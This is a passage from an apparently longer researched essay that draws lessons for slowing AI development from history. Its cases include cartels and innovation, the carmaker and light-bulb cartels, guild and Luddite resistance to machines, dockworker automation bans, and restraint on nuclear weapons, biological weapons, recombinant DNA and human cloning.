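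Patent filings by colluding firms rose by 28 per cent relative to the comparison group, or about 13 extra patents per firm each year. Filings of patents in the top tenth of their field by later citations rose by 20 per cent, and the firms patented in a wider range of fields. Research spending, which Kang could measure only for listed companies, rose by 16 per cent. The firms were therefore doing more research, not merely patenting things they would previously have kept secret.

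The evidence from break-ups is weaker. Patenting drifted back to its earlier level over several years, but the average fall in the first four years was only 7 per cent and was not statistically significant. The fall in research spending was not significant either, although patents weighted by citations did fall significantly. A slow decline is plausible, since companies do not abandon every project as soon as a cartel ends. Kang cites Levenstein and Suslow for the view that legal rather than economic factors end cartels, but their 2010 paper considers and rejects that idea. If members confess when a cartel is no longer profitable, declining prospects could explain both the break-up and the fall in research.

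Firms also choose whether to form a cartel, and Kang does not claim to have shown that collusion caused the increase. But the pattern fits Schumpeter's explanation. A cartel also lets competitors outside it charge higher prices, and their patenting rose by about 6 per cent. From this, Kang estimates that extra money accounts for at least a quarter of the effect, and that managers' greater confidence in future profits may account for much of the rest. The more detailed evidence about money is fragile because it comes from comparing groups of only nine or ten colluding firms.

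The increase was concentrated in strong cartels and in industries where patenting was already common or growing fast. AI offers many technical opportunities, so an agreement among AI companies to keep prices high might even speed up their research.

Other studies reach different conclusions about how cartels affect innovation. Britain's Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956 led most registered cartels to give up their agreements. George Symeonidis, whose work Levenstein and Suslow review, found no change afterwards in the number of innovations from research-intensive industries. VoxEU's *How pay delay affects competition and innovation pharmaceutical industry* describes a case closer to Arrow's argument. Makers of branded drugs had been paying makers of cheap generic copies to delay launching them. In 2013 a US Supreme Court ruling made such deals legally riskier, and the drug companies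 exposed to the new competition then started more clinical trials and suspended fewer. The ruling may also have discouraged new innovators from entering, so its overall effect is unclear.

These results may differ because the drug deals protected an existing product from competition, which reduced the need for a new one. Members of a price cartel may still be able to win customers from one another with a better product, and the higher price makes each customer worth more.

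### Why an agreement on the technology is different

Suppose a firm makes $10 on each sale, and a better product would bring it 100 more sales. Developing that product is worthwhile if the research costs less than $1,000. If a cartel raises the profit on each sale to $15, the limit rises to $1,500. (The benefit is smaller if the cartel also fixes market shares, because the firm can't keep the extra customers.) If the members instead agree not to sell the better product, the research earns nothing, however high the price. Kang's result therefore doesn't suggest that an agreement to restrict the technology itself would fail to slow it down.

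Such an agreement has to cover the right things, because competition tends to move to whatever is still allowed. In British industries that advertised heavily, firms spent slightly less on advertising after their cartels ended, apparently because they had been advertising instead of competing on price. German coal and Norwegian cement producers responded to higher cartel prices by investing more. The European steel cartels dealt with this by agreeing on the type and amount of investment members could make. If AI developers agreed to limit only training compute, they might put more money into algorithms and data.

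### American carmakers and smog

On 10 January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. Under a 1955 agreement they shared the relevant patents without royalties, so a company that invented a better device could not keep it from its rivals. According to the complaint, they also agreed to install new equipment only on a common date.

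The delays specified in the complaint were short. The carmakers could have fitted all their 1962 models with a device that returns leaking gases from the crankcase to the engine, but allegedly agreed to wait until the 1963 models outside California. In 1964 they told California's regulators that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own systems.

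The case never went to trial. The companies agreed to a consent decree, which a federal court approved in October 1969. They admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a ban on such agreements and promised to license the patents without royalties. The alleged conspiracy had lasted about 16 years, but the delays that the department could date were about one model year each. The larger loss may have been research that the companies never did, which nobody can measure.

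The California episode shows that an outsider can defeat an agreement on technology without taking any of the members' customers. The independent suppliers, which did not make cars, only had to show the regulator that the carmakers' claim was false.

### German carmakers and exhaust cleaning

The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) concerned an agreement that ran from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014 between Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. Their engineers were developing a system that sprays AdBlue, a urea solution, into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* explains that the system is central to cutting these emissions by 90 per cent, and that the size of the AdBlue tank and the rate of consumption determine how far a car can go between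 refills.

The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and came to a shared understanding of average AdBlue consumption. Each then knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. According to DieselNet, this was the first EU cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development.

Daimler reported the cartel and escaped a fine of €727 million. The other two companies settled for a total of €875 million. Autocar Professional's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech* reports that Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million. The Commission did not inspect the companies' premises until October 2017, three years after the conduct had ended, so its investigation cannot have stopped the cartel.

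It is hard to say how much this agreement delayed. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) quotes the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, as saying that the companies' legitimate cooperation had brought the technology to market "swiftly". The agreement held back any improvement beyond the legal minimum. The same meetings could therefore have sped up the basic system while slowing the development of its best versions.

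### The light-bulb cartel

In December 1924 the world's leading lamp makers agreed in Geneva to form the Phoebus cartel. Its members included Osram of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands, Compagnie des Lampes of France, Tungsram of Hungary and Tokyo Electric of Japan. General Electric took part indirectly, through foreign subsidiaries and patent agreements. The cartel divided up markets and set a life of 1,000 hours for ordinary household bulbs, many of which had previously lasted 1,500 to 2,000 hours.

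Members sent samples to a central laboratory in Switzerland and paid fines if their bulbs lasted too long. The historian Markus Krajewski, in *The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* (2014), reports that the average bulb life fell from about 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in the financial year 1933–34. Some members tried to evade the limit by designing bulbs for a slightly higher voltage than their customers used, which made them last longer, and the head of Philips complained that these bulbs were hurting sales. Cheap Japanese bulbs and a Scandinavian cooperative also put pressure on the cartel, and the Second World War ended it long before its planned end in 1955.

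The usual defence is that a short life was a technical trade-off. A hotter filament turns more of its electricity into light, but it also evaporates faster. Running a bulb at 5 per cent below its intended voltage typically nearly doubles its life but cuts its light by about 16 per cent. If electricity is expensive and bulbs are cheap, a longer-lasting bulb may cost more overall for the same light. In 1951 Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission accepted that 1,000 hours was a reasonable compromise, and dismissed the charge that the cartel had shortened the life of bulbs to sell more of them.

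This is a good defence of the 1,000-hour figure, but it does not explain the fines. A manufacturer convinced that 1,000 hours was best for its customers would not have needed a fine to stop it selling longer-lasting bulbs, and some customers, such as those with hard-to-reach lights, would have preferred them. The complaint from Philips was about sales, not wasted electricity. The cartel probably restricted choice for profit, but it is a poor example of rivals suppressing a plainly better technology. It also did not delay a discovery, since members already knew how to make the longer-lasting bulbs.

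### How far these cases resemble an AI slowdown

The carmakers had several advantages that AI developers lack. One agreement involved four companies and the other involved three groups. The companies in each agreement shared a home country and met regularly for legitimate technical work. AI developers are spread across rival countries, and a company in one may have no reason to trust an assurance from a company in another.

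Carmakers also had little to gain by breaking the agreement. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people outside the car, so few buyers would have switched brands for it, and a carmaker that defected would have raised its costs for little extra revenue. AI customers, by contrast, pay mainly for greater capability, so a developer that broke a slowdown could gain a great deal of business, and possibly a lead that nobody could overcome.

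Finally, the carmakers saved money by holding back while the public breathed the pollution. In an AI slowdown, developers would instead give up revenue to protect the public, and themselves if they share the danger. The car cases are therefore good evidence that rivals can jointly delay a technology they would rather not pay for, but weak evidence that they can delay one they are eager to sell.

The Phoebus cartel is closer to what an AI agreement would need. It operated across borders, set a limit that a laboratory could measure, and fined violators. It also covered the product that members competed to sell. Its members still looked for loopholes in the limit, and some producers never joined.

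## Guilds, workers and rulers who resisted labour-saving machines

Unlike the Phoebus lamp makers, who had to police themselves, craft guilds could call on the law. Guilds were associations of master craftsmen that ran most urban trades in Europe from the Middle Ages to the late eighteenth century. A charter from a prince or town council gave each guild's members the sole right to practise their trade in their area. Some guilds used this power against machines that threatened their members' livelihoods, and these efforts are probably the closest historical match to a ban meant to stop AI from displacing people.

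### How a guild could stop a machine

An inventor with a loom that did the work of several weavers could not legally use it in a town without joining the weavers' guild, which usually required years of training under a master. As a member, he had to follow the guild's rules, and its officers could search his workshop. If he broke the rules, the guild could ask the authorities to stop him.

These powers were weaker than they sound. In a 1998 article defending the guilds, the historian S. R. Epstein points out that London's coopers visited no more than 30 workplaces every three months in the seventeenth century, when the city's population was approaching half a million. Inspectors usually saw only the finished product, so a master could quietly change how he made it. Craftsmen also resented searches that might reveal their trade secrets, and AI companies would object to inspectors for the same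 reason.

Guild members often disagreed about machines. Richer masters could afford them, while poorer masters and hired workers depended on their skill for a living and had more to lose. In sixteenth-century Liège, for example, small drapers opposed improved looms because they expected larger producers to benefit. Epstein finds that guilds were most likely to restrict competition in a slump, and that they needed political support to enforce the restrictions. Dutch guilds restricted competition systematically only when the economy stagnated after the mid-seventeenth century, and only with their towns' approval.

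Sometimes the authorities themselves blocked new techniques. In 1728 French state inspectors destroyed new cloth-finishing machinery that artisans in Languedoc had devised. In 1732 they opposed a device much like the flying shuttle, which made weaving faster and appeared in England the next year. France also banned the printing of cotton cloth from 1686 to 1759. Crosby (2015) notes that this ban lasted much longer than any other European country's, and disputes the usual view that it was meant throughout to protect the older textile trades.

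A guild's authority ended at the border of its town or territory. Epstein writes that "what one guild refused another was likely to adopt", and rulers competed for skilled workers. In the 1630s a glassmaker from Murano, near Venice, moved to England for five to ten times his Venetian earnings. Guilds tried to forbid emigration, but weak governments could rarely enforce the bans.

### The ribbon loom

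The ribbon loom, also called the Dutch or engine loom, wove several ribbons at once and was up to eight times as productive as the traditional hand loom. Epstein dates its early history, and Karl Marx lists the German bans on it in *Capital* (1867).

| Place | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Danzig | about 1579 | The authorities suppressed the loom |
| Holland | 1604 | An inventor obtained a patent for it |
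| London | about 1614 | Weavers began to use it |
| Basel | about 1670 | Ribbon makers adopted a Dutch design |
| Holy Roman Empire | 1685 | The emperor banned it throughout Germany |
| Holy Roman Empire | 1719 | A later emperor renewed the ban |
| Saxony | 1765 | The government openly permitted it |

According to a story that Marx repeats, Danzig's council had the loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned because it feared the machine would put many people out of work. Whether or not the story is true, Holland gave the loom legal protection 25 years later. In London, merchants and richer master weavers introduced it against fierce opposition from the small masters and hired workers of their own guild.

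The imperial ban seems to have lasted much longer, since 80 years passed before Saxony openly allowed the loom. But the emperor renewed the edict, which suggests that some people disobeyed it, and Basel was outside his control. Ribbon makers there placed the looms with cottage weavers in the countryside, and the Historisches Museum Basel credits the loom with finally giving them an advantage over their French competitors. The bans therefore did not prevent the machine's use, but they delayed it in some German towns, perhaps by several generations, and helped its users elsewhere.

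A ban on a machine also doesn't keep out cheap goods made with that machine abroad. A German town that banned the loom could protect its weavers only if it also kept out ribbons from Basel. A country that banned AI from office work would find imports harder to block, because foreign companies can deliver office work over the internet.

### Whether guilds held technology back in general

The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in *Rehabilitating the guilds* (2008), a reply to Epstein, that guilds harmed quality, skills and innovation, and that industry flourished where they decayed. Her book *The European Guilds* tests rival theories against more than 17,000 observations, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Economics.

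Her main case is worsted weaving, a branch of the wool trade, in the German state of Württemberg. Between 1619 and 1621 an Italian merchant came at the prince's invitation to introduce French and Dutch techniques. The local guilds of merchants, dyers and weavers opposed him so strongly that he left and refused every invitation to return. These guilds survived for centuries, even though Dutch and English weavers used better methods, because trade barriers, transport costs and political coercion protected their markets. The West Riding of Yorkshire, which had almost no guilds, built the most successful worsted industry in eighteenth-century Europe.

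Württemberg is good evidence that a local restraint can survive foreign competition for some time. It is weaker evidence that guilds alone made the industry backward, since Yorkshire differed in many other ways.

Epstein thought that guilds helped techniques spread by making sure that masters trained apprentices and by encouraging craftsmen to work close together. He cited an estimate that labour productivity in the guild-controlled trade of high-quality woollen cloth rose by about 240 per cent between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries. He also argued that guilds sometimes had good reasons to refuse a machine. Makers of fine cloth resisted early fulling mills, which pounded cloth to thicken it, because the mills damaged the fabric, and they dropped their opposition once the mills improved. Concern for quality explains some refusals, but guilds would not usually have needed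 to ban a machine that ruined the product, because customers would have rejected the result.

Epstein and Prak, in *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400–1800*, accept that craftsmen often disliked innovations that replaced labour with capital, but deny that they disliked innovation itself. Pfister (2008), in *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, a study of the ribbon loom, accepts that guilds opposed new techniques in specific circumstances but thinks historians generalise too easily from this. Historians therefore disagree much more about the overall effect of guilds than about whether a guild would fight a machine that made its members' skills worthless. A guild could well have sped up technical progress overall while holding back that one machine.

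### The Luddites and the British state

Workers without a guild's legal powers could still break machines, and English workers had done so for more than a century before the Luddites began their attacks in the Midlands in February 1811. The Luddites' main target was the stocking frame, a knitting machine invented more than two centuries earlier. According to a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused its inventor, William Lee, a patent because the machine would make beggars of her hand-knitters. By 1811 there were about 25,000 frames.

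Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, reports that the first wave of Luddites destroyed about 1,000 knitting frames in at least 100 attacks. That was 4 per cent of the total, too few to stop mechanised knitting. The Luddites may not have been trying to stop it, since they usually spared machines that they did not regard as new or as a threat to jobs. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, argues that protesters of the period mostly objected to what machinery did to labour and society. In the Nottingham hosiery trade, the Luddites won higher wages for a while and an end to "cut-ups", a practice they objected to.

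Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in February 1812, and the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had when he began his campaign against Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808. More than thirty Luddites were hanged in 1812 and 1813. According to a VoxEU column, the conflict was over within six years, whereas many guilds had blocked technology for much of the Middle Ages.

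English machine-breakers had more success in a few other places. After violent protests in the West Country between 1799 and 1802, the gig mill, which raised the nap on woollen cloth, did not return to the area until after 1815. An attack in Leicester in 1787 seems to have discouraged mechanised spinning there for a generation. But both successes were local. The West Country was already losing its place in the wool trade to Yorkshire, so the gig mill's absence delayed mechanisation in one declining district and probably had little effect on British industry as a whole.

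### Why machine-breaking mattered more in France

Horn argues that machine-breaking had a much larger effect in France, even though it was less of a tradition there. On 14 July 1789, the day a crowd in Paris stormed the Bastille, a few hundred wool workers forced their way past royal troops into a manufacturing suburb of Rouen and smashed English-style textile machines. By the end of the year's unrest, rioters in the area had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, machines that spun many threads at once. These included nearly all the jennies that Norman manufacturers had recently bought from Britain or built on the English model.

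The lasting damage was that manufacturers became less willing to try again. In Troyes, a crowd killed the mayor, Claude Huez, in September 1789. He was accused on placards around the city of having "favored machines", among other things. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although this would put at least 800 people out of work. Leading textile firms quietly dropped their plans to buy machines, and in 1791 hundreds of women who spun by hand stopped another attempt to introduce spinning jennies. Substantial investment did not resume until Napoleon's Consulate, which began in 1799, a delay of about ten years.

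Some of the technology moved elsewhere. Jacques Sauvade spent six years in Saint-Étienne developing water-powered machinery to make metal tableware. In September 1789 local fork-makers and others wrecked it and burned his workshop. He recovered 1,500 of the 5,000 livres he had invested, then took his fork-making to the Vosges, in eastern France, where the workers accepted machines. The industry flourished there well into the nineteenth century but died out around Saint-Étienne. Zurich-style ribbon machines also stalled in Saint-Étienne until the Consulate, more than 200 years after Danzig's ban. In Paris, ribbon makers petitioned the legislature in 1791 to forbid such machines throughout the country, and threatened to break them if it refused.

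Horn's explanation is that British manufacturers could count on the state to crush resistance, while French manufacturers had watched their own state lose control. After mobs attacked his machines, James Hargreaves, the English inventor of the spinning jenny, moved to Nottinghamshire, an area with its own reputation for machine-breaking. Sauvade, by contrast, looked for a place where nobody would attack him. Horn writes that by 1815 contemporaries thought Britain was about a generation ahead of France in technology.

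It is hard to know how much of that gap machine-breaking caused. France also went through revolution, economic collapse and two decades of war, and Horn lists shortages of raw materials and skilled labour, smuggling and the fortunes of war among the reasons that mechanisation faltered under Napoleon. The historians Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel thought that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle. The encyclopedia article *Machine Breaking* reports that historians attribute the attacks of 1789 more to revolutionary fever than to hatred of machines. That is compatible with Horn's argument, because a manufacturer whose workshop has burned down has reason to be cautious whatever the crowd's motive was. Horn's best evidence is from Troyes, where manufacturers said in a petition why they had stopped investing, and his claim about France as a whole is much less secure.

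### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best statistical evidence comes from English farming. Threshing, which separates grain from straw, was the main winter work for farm labourers. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2019), say that horse- or water-powered threshers could do months of this work in weeks. From 1830 to 1832 labourers burned farm buildings, broke threshing machines and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. Caprettini and Voth count 3,000 riots, according to Unassuming Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots; Workers and Threshing Machines in the 1830s*, while Horn counts more than 1,500 incidents.

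Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements to identify which parishes had threshing machines. The published version of their paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports riots in 13.6 per cent of parishes without machines and 26.1 per cent of parishes with them. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would distort this comparison. The economists therefore also used soil as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects the number of machines but should not affect riots in any other way. Heavy clay soil suits wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably. Parishes with more clay soil had more machines, and analysis using this instrument confirmed that the machines caused unrest. The method's weakness is that wheat-growing parishes may have differed in other ways that made labourers angrier, such as how much their work depended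 on the season.

According to the abstract in American Economic Review: Insights, riots were less common where labourers could find other jobs, and the machines had a stronger effect on rioting where enclosure, the conversion of common land to private property, had made workers poorer. This suggests that governments could reduce resistance to AI by limiting the harm to the people it displaces.

The riots also seem to have delayed mechanisation. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that patenting and the adoption of new farm technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The abstract of the published version omits this finding, so it deserves less confidence than the finding on causes. But Horn independently reports that threshing machines did not return to most of southern England in similar numbers for at least a generation.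 The delay lasted this long despite severe repression, in which courts sent more than 200 machine-breakers to Australia. A farmer could avoid the risk of arson by threshing by hand at some extra cost, whereas a cotton manufacturer who gave up machines would probably have lost his business to competitors.

### Frey's explanation and its critics

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that whether resistance succeeded depended on the interests of rulers. For most of history, he writes, rulers had little to gain from machines that replaced workers and much to fear from the unrest, so they tended to side with the guilds. In Britain, the government sided with the inventors after merchants and manufacturers gained political influence and competition with other states made falling behind more dangerous to it than riots at home.

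Frey's explanation fits Danzig and the Luddites well, but it fits France less well. The French state had wholeheartedly supported mechanisation before 1789, and its interests were much like Britain's, but after that it could no longer protect the machines. The ribbon loom is also hard for Frey to explain, because it reached London around 1614, long before merchants and manufacturers had much power over the government. The economic historian Robert Allen offers a less political explanation. Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so machines that saved labour and burned fuel paid for themselves sooner there than in France.

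The theory can also fit every case, because historians can too easily infer a ruler's interests from what the ruler did. The theory is more useful as a prediction. If Frey is right, a government that thinks its military position depends on AI will override workers who object to AI, unless those workers can threaten the government more than its foreign rivals do. Modern workers have votes and legal unions, which the Luddites lacked.

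### The American ports

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have won one of the strictest modern limits on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), went on strike for three days in October 2024. In February 2025 its members ratified a six-year contract that runs to 30 September 2030 and raises wages by about 62 per cent.

The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers may still add semi-automated equipment, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves but leave the final placement to a person, but they must agree on staffing with the union. According to news reports, the 2025 terms guarantee at least one additional job for each new crane of this kind. The contract therefore delays full automation at these ports until at least late 2030 and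 makes partial automation less profitable in the meantime.

The union has an advantage that Danzig's weavers lacked, because a port is hard to move. Shippers can send some cargo through the West Coast, Canada or Mexico, but goods for New York or Savannah cost more to deliver that way. West Coast dockworkers instead agreed in 1960 to let employers bring in machines in return for a fund of about $29 million for early retirement and guaranteed pay. Their later contracts allowed the automated terminals now operating at Los Angeles and Long Beach.

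How much the ban costs depends on whether automated ports work better, and the evidence is mixed. A 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that automation cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent but also cut their productivity by 7 to 15 per cent. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The ILA may have won its ban fairly easily because employers were giving up little. Employers would probably resist harder if better AI made the machines clearly superior.

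After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters settled for a contract that controlled how studios used AI. Under the contract, AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not require writers to use it. This protected writers' pay and credit, but it did not stop anyone from developing AI or stop producers outside the agreement from using it.

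## Governments and scientists who banned or paused a technology

Guilds, rioters and unions mostly fought over machines that already existed. Governments and scientists have sometimes gone further and declined to build a technology, or given up one that worked. Two research projects have collected such cases to learn what they imply for AI.

### How the cases came to be on the lists

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, introduces a larger collection in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). It covers technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many of their contemporaries thought them inevitable. His working list had about 160 candidates. Maas says many of them need much more investigation, and that his ratings of how strongly people held back are subjective. The examples include weather control, nuclear-powered aircraft and a 10-gigaton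 bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have had 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Another example is mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to profit substantially from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then study the promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they had investigated by October 2023: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists eleven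 others only as "plausible".

Both projects looked for cases of restraint, so neither can show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Estimating that would require a list of every technology that people seriously tried to stop, including those that went ahead. The collections can show that restraint is possible and suggest which circumstances favour it.

Maas thinks his list is too short. People remember the weapons that armies built and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the weapons that nobody built. Historians may also assume that a state dropped a project because it would never have worked, when the real reason was a treaty or a fear of the risks.

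The opposite mistake is to treat a technology that people abandoned because it worked badly as a case of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring. In an online reply, Gietelink Oldenziel called this deeply implausible, and he is probably right. He argued that batteries were far too weak until recently, and that the energy they store per kilogram rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Teller's bomb may be a similar case, since smaller bombs could already destroy any city.

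Korzekwa (2023) writes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines might have brought the vaccines to the public more than a month earlier, which could have been worth trillions of dollars to the world. But Pfizer and Moderna would not necessarily have sold more vaccine, so the companies themselves may have had little temptation to run such trials. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation.

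The useful questions about each case are therefore who would have gained by breaking the restraint, whether others would have noticed, how long it held and what ended it. The seven cases below are famous rather than randomly chosen, and two look less successful than their reputations suggest.

### Nuclear weapons

Physicists tried to hold back the atomic bomb before anyone knew how to make one. From 1939 Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists stopped publishing in 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov cited their silence as a clue when he urged Stalin to build a bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilard had at best limited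 or ambiguous success.

The first attempt at a worldwide ban also failed. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) records that five days earlier, American intelligence had still put the most probable date at mid-1953.

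Later forecasts instead overestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes John F. Kennedy's warning in October 1960 that "10, 15, or 20 nations" would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Four countries had tested a bomb when he spoke, and China became the fifth in 1964. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, forecast that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, according to Asterisk magazine. Four of the eight (China, Israel, India and South Africa) eventually built one, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states today.

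Kennedy spoke of "capacity", which many more than nine countries have. Yusuf thinks early forecasters went wrong by assuming that a country able to build a bomb would want one. Unlike the other cases, nuclear weapons have a reasonably complete count of attempts. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. So most countries that considered the bomb never got it, but most that launched a programme did. Some of the others were forced to stop, as Iraq was after the 1991 Gulf War.

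Scholars disagree about how much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deserves for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Waltz Responds*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz gives it very little and argues that most countries felt secure enough without nuclear weapons. But many of them felt secure because a superpower had promised to defend them, and Yusuf lists such guarantees, along with threats of punishment, among the things that slowed the spread. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) adds that a civilian nuclear programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and makes sanctions more costly to the country. Governments adopted many of these measures because they feared a wave of new nuclear states, so forecasts of such a wave may have helped to prevent it.

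Restraint has limited the number of states with nuclear weapons but has never eliminated the weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising after decades of decline.

### Biological weapons

Bill Joy's model was the United States' renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and possession but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositary governments, soon began the largest biological weapons programme in history. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people.

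In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and many Western scientists found that plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

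The United States kept its side of the bargain even though its main rival was cheating. But it had little need for biological weapons, because it already had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological ones would add much. The Soviet breach also did little to change the balance of power. A government that spent 17 years secretly building much more powerful AI might gain a great deal more, so a treaty without inspections would be far riskier for AI than it was for biological weapons.

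### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then deliberately went back to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns brought gunmaking under central control and required an official licence for each order, and production dwindled. Perrin thought samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

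Maas lists Japan as having banned firearms for 250 years, but historians of Japan doubt that this was a ban. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes villages that kept large numbers of guns to protect crops from wild animals. Feudal lords also kept guns in their armouries. Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1850s, so armies had little reason to buy more or better guns, regardless of what samurai thought of them.

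These objections leave a more modest case. Military technology stood still for two centuries under one government that controlled the workshops, faced no foreign invader and had strong reasons to keep weapons away from its domestic rivals. A single country today could copy the licensing system, but it would still have foreign rivals.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a laboratory might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 140 participants agreed to replace the seven-month-old moratorium with safety rules that required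 stronger containment for riskier experiments.

A scientist who broke the moratorium would have struggled to benefit, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and a paper would have revealed the breach. The pause was also short, and it covered work that the scientists expected to resume.

Competition soon put more strain on the rules that followed. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule before the National Institutes of Health had certified it, and then destroyed the results. The rules applied to federally funded research, so they did not cover Genentech, a new private company. Genentech also used a synthetic gene, which would have been exempt from the strictest requirements even if the rules had applied. It produced human insulin in 1978.

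*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) cites Asilomar among its evidence that balanced, adaptive regulation lets new industries thrive. The biotechnology industry did thrive, but largely because the hazards scientists feared did not appear, and regulators relaxed the rules from the late 1970s. The episode gives little guidance on what would have happened if the experiments had proved both dangerous and profitable.

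### Cloned and gene-edited people

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning, although the United States never passed a federal ban and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005. Nearly thirty years after Dolly was announced, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

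The restraint on human cloning may have the best record of any in the collections, but the temptation to clone people is weak. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a similar failure rate in humans would mean many miscarriages and sick babies. Few people want a clone badly enough to accept that risk. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger's essay on the AI Impacts blog, mentions that nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers. However, an army would have to wait about eighteen years for each cloned recruit.

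Editing an embryo's genes, which makes changes that the child's descendants can inherit, is more tempting and much easier. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He expected acclaim, but scientists around the world condemned him. Several American researchers had known of his plans but not made them public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a specific crime.

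The taboo therefore failed to prevent the first breach but seems to have discouraged imitators. Parents who want to avoid a genetic disease can usually have embryos screened instead, which reduces demand for editing. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million for research into whether doctors could edit embryos safely.

### Mirror-image bacteria

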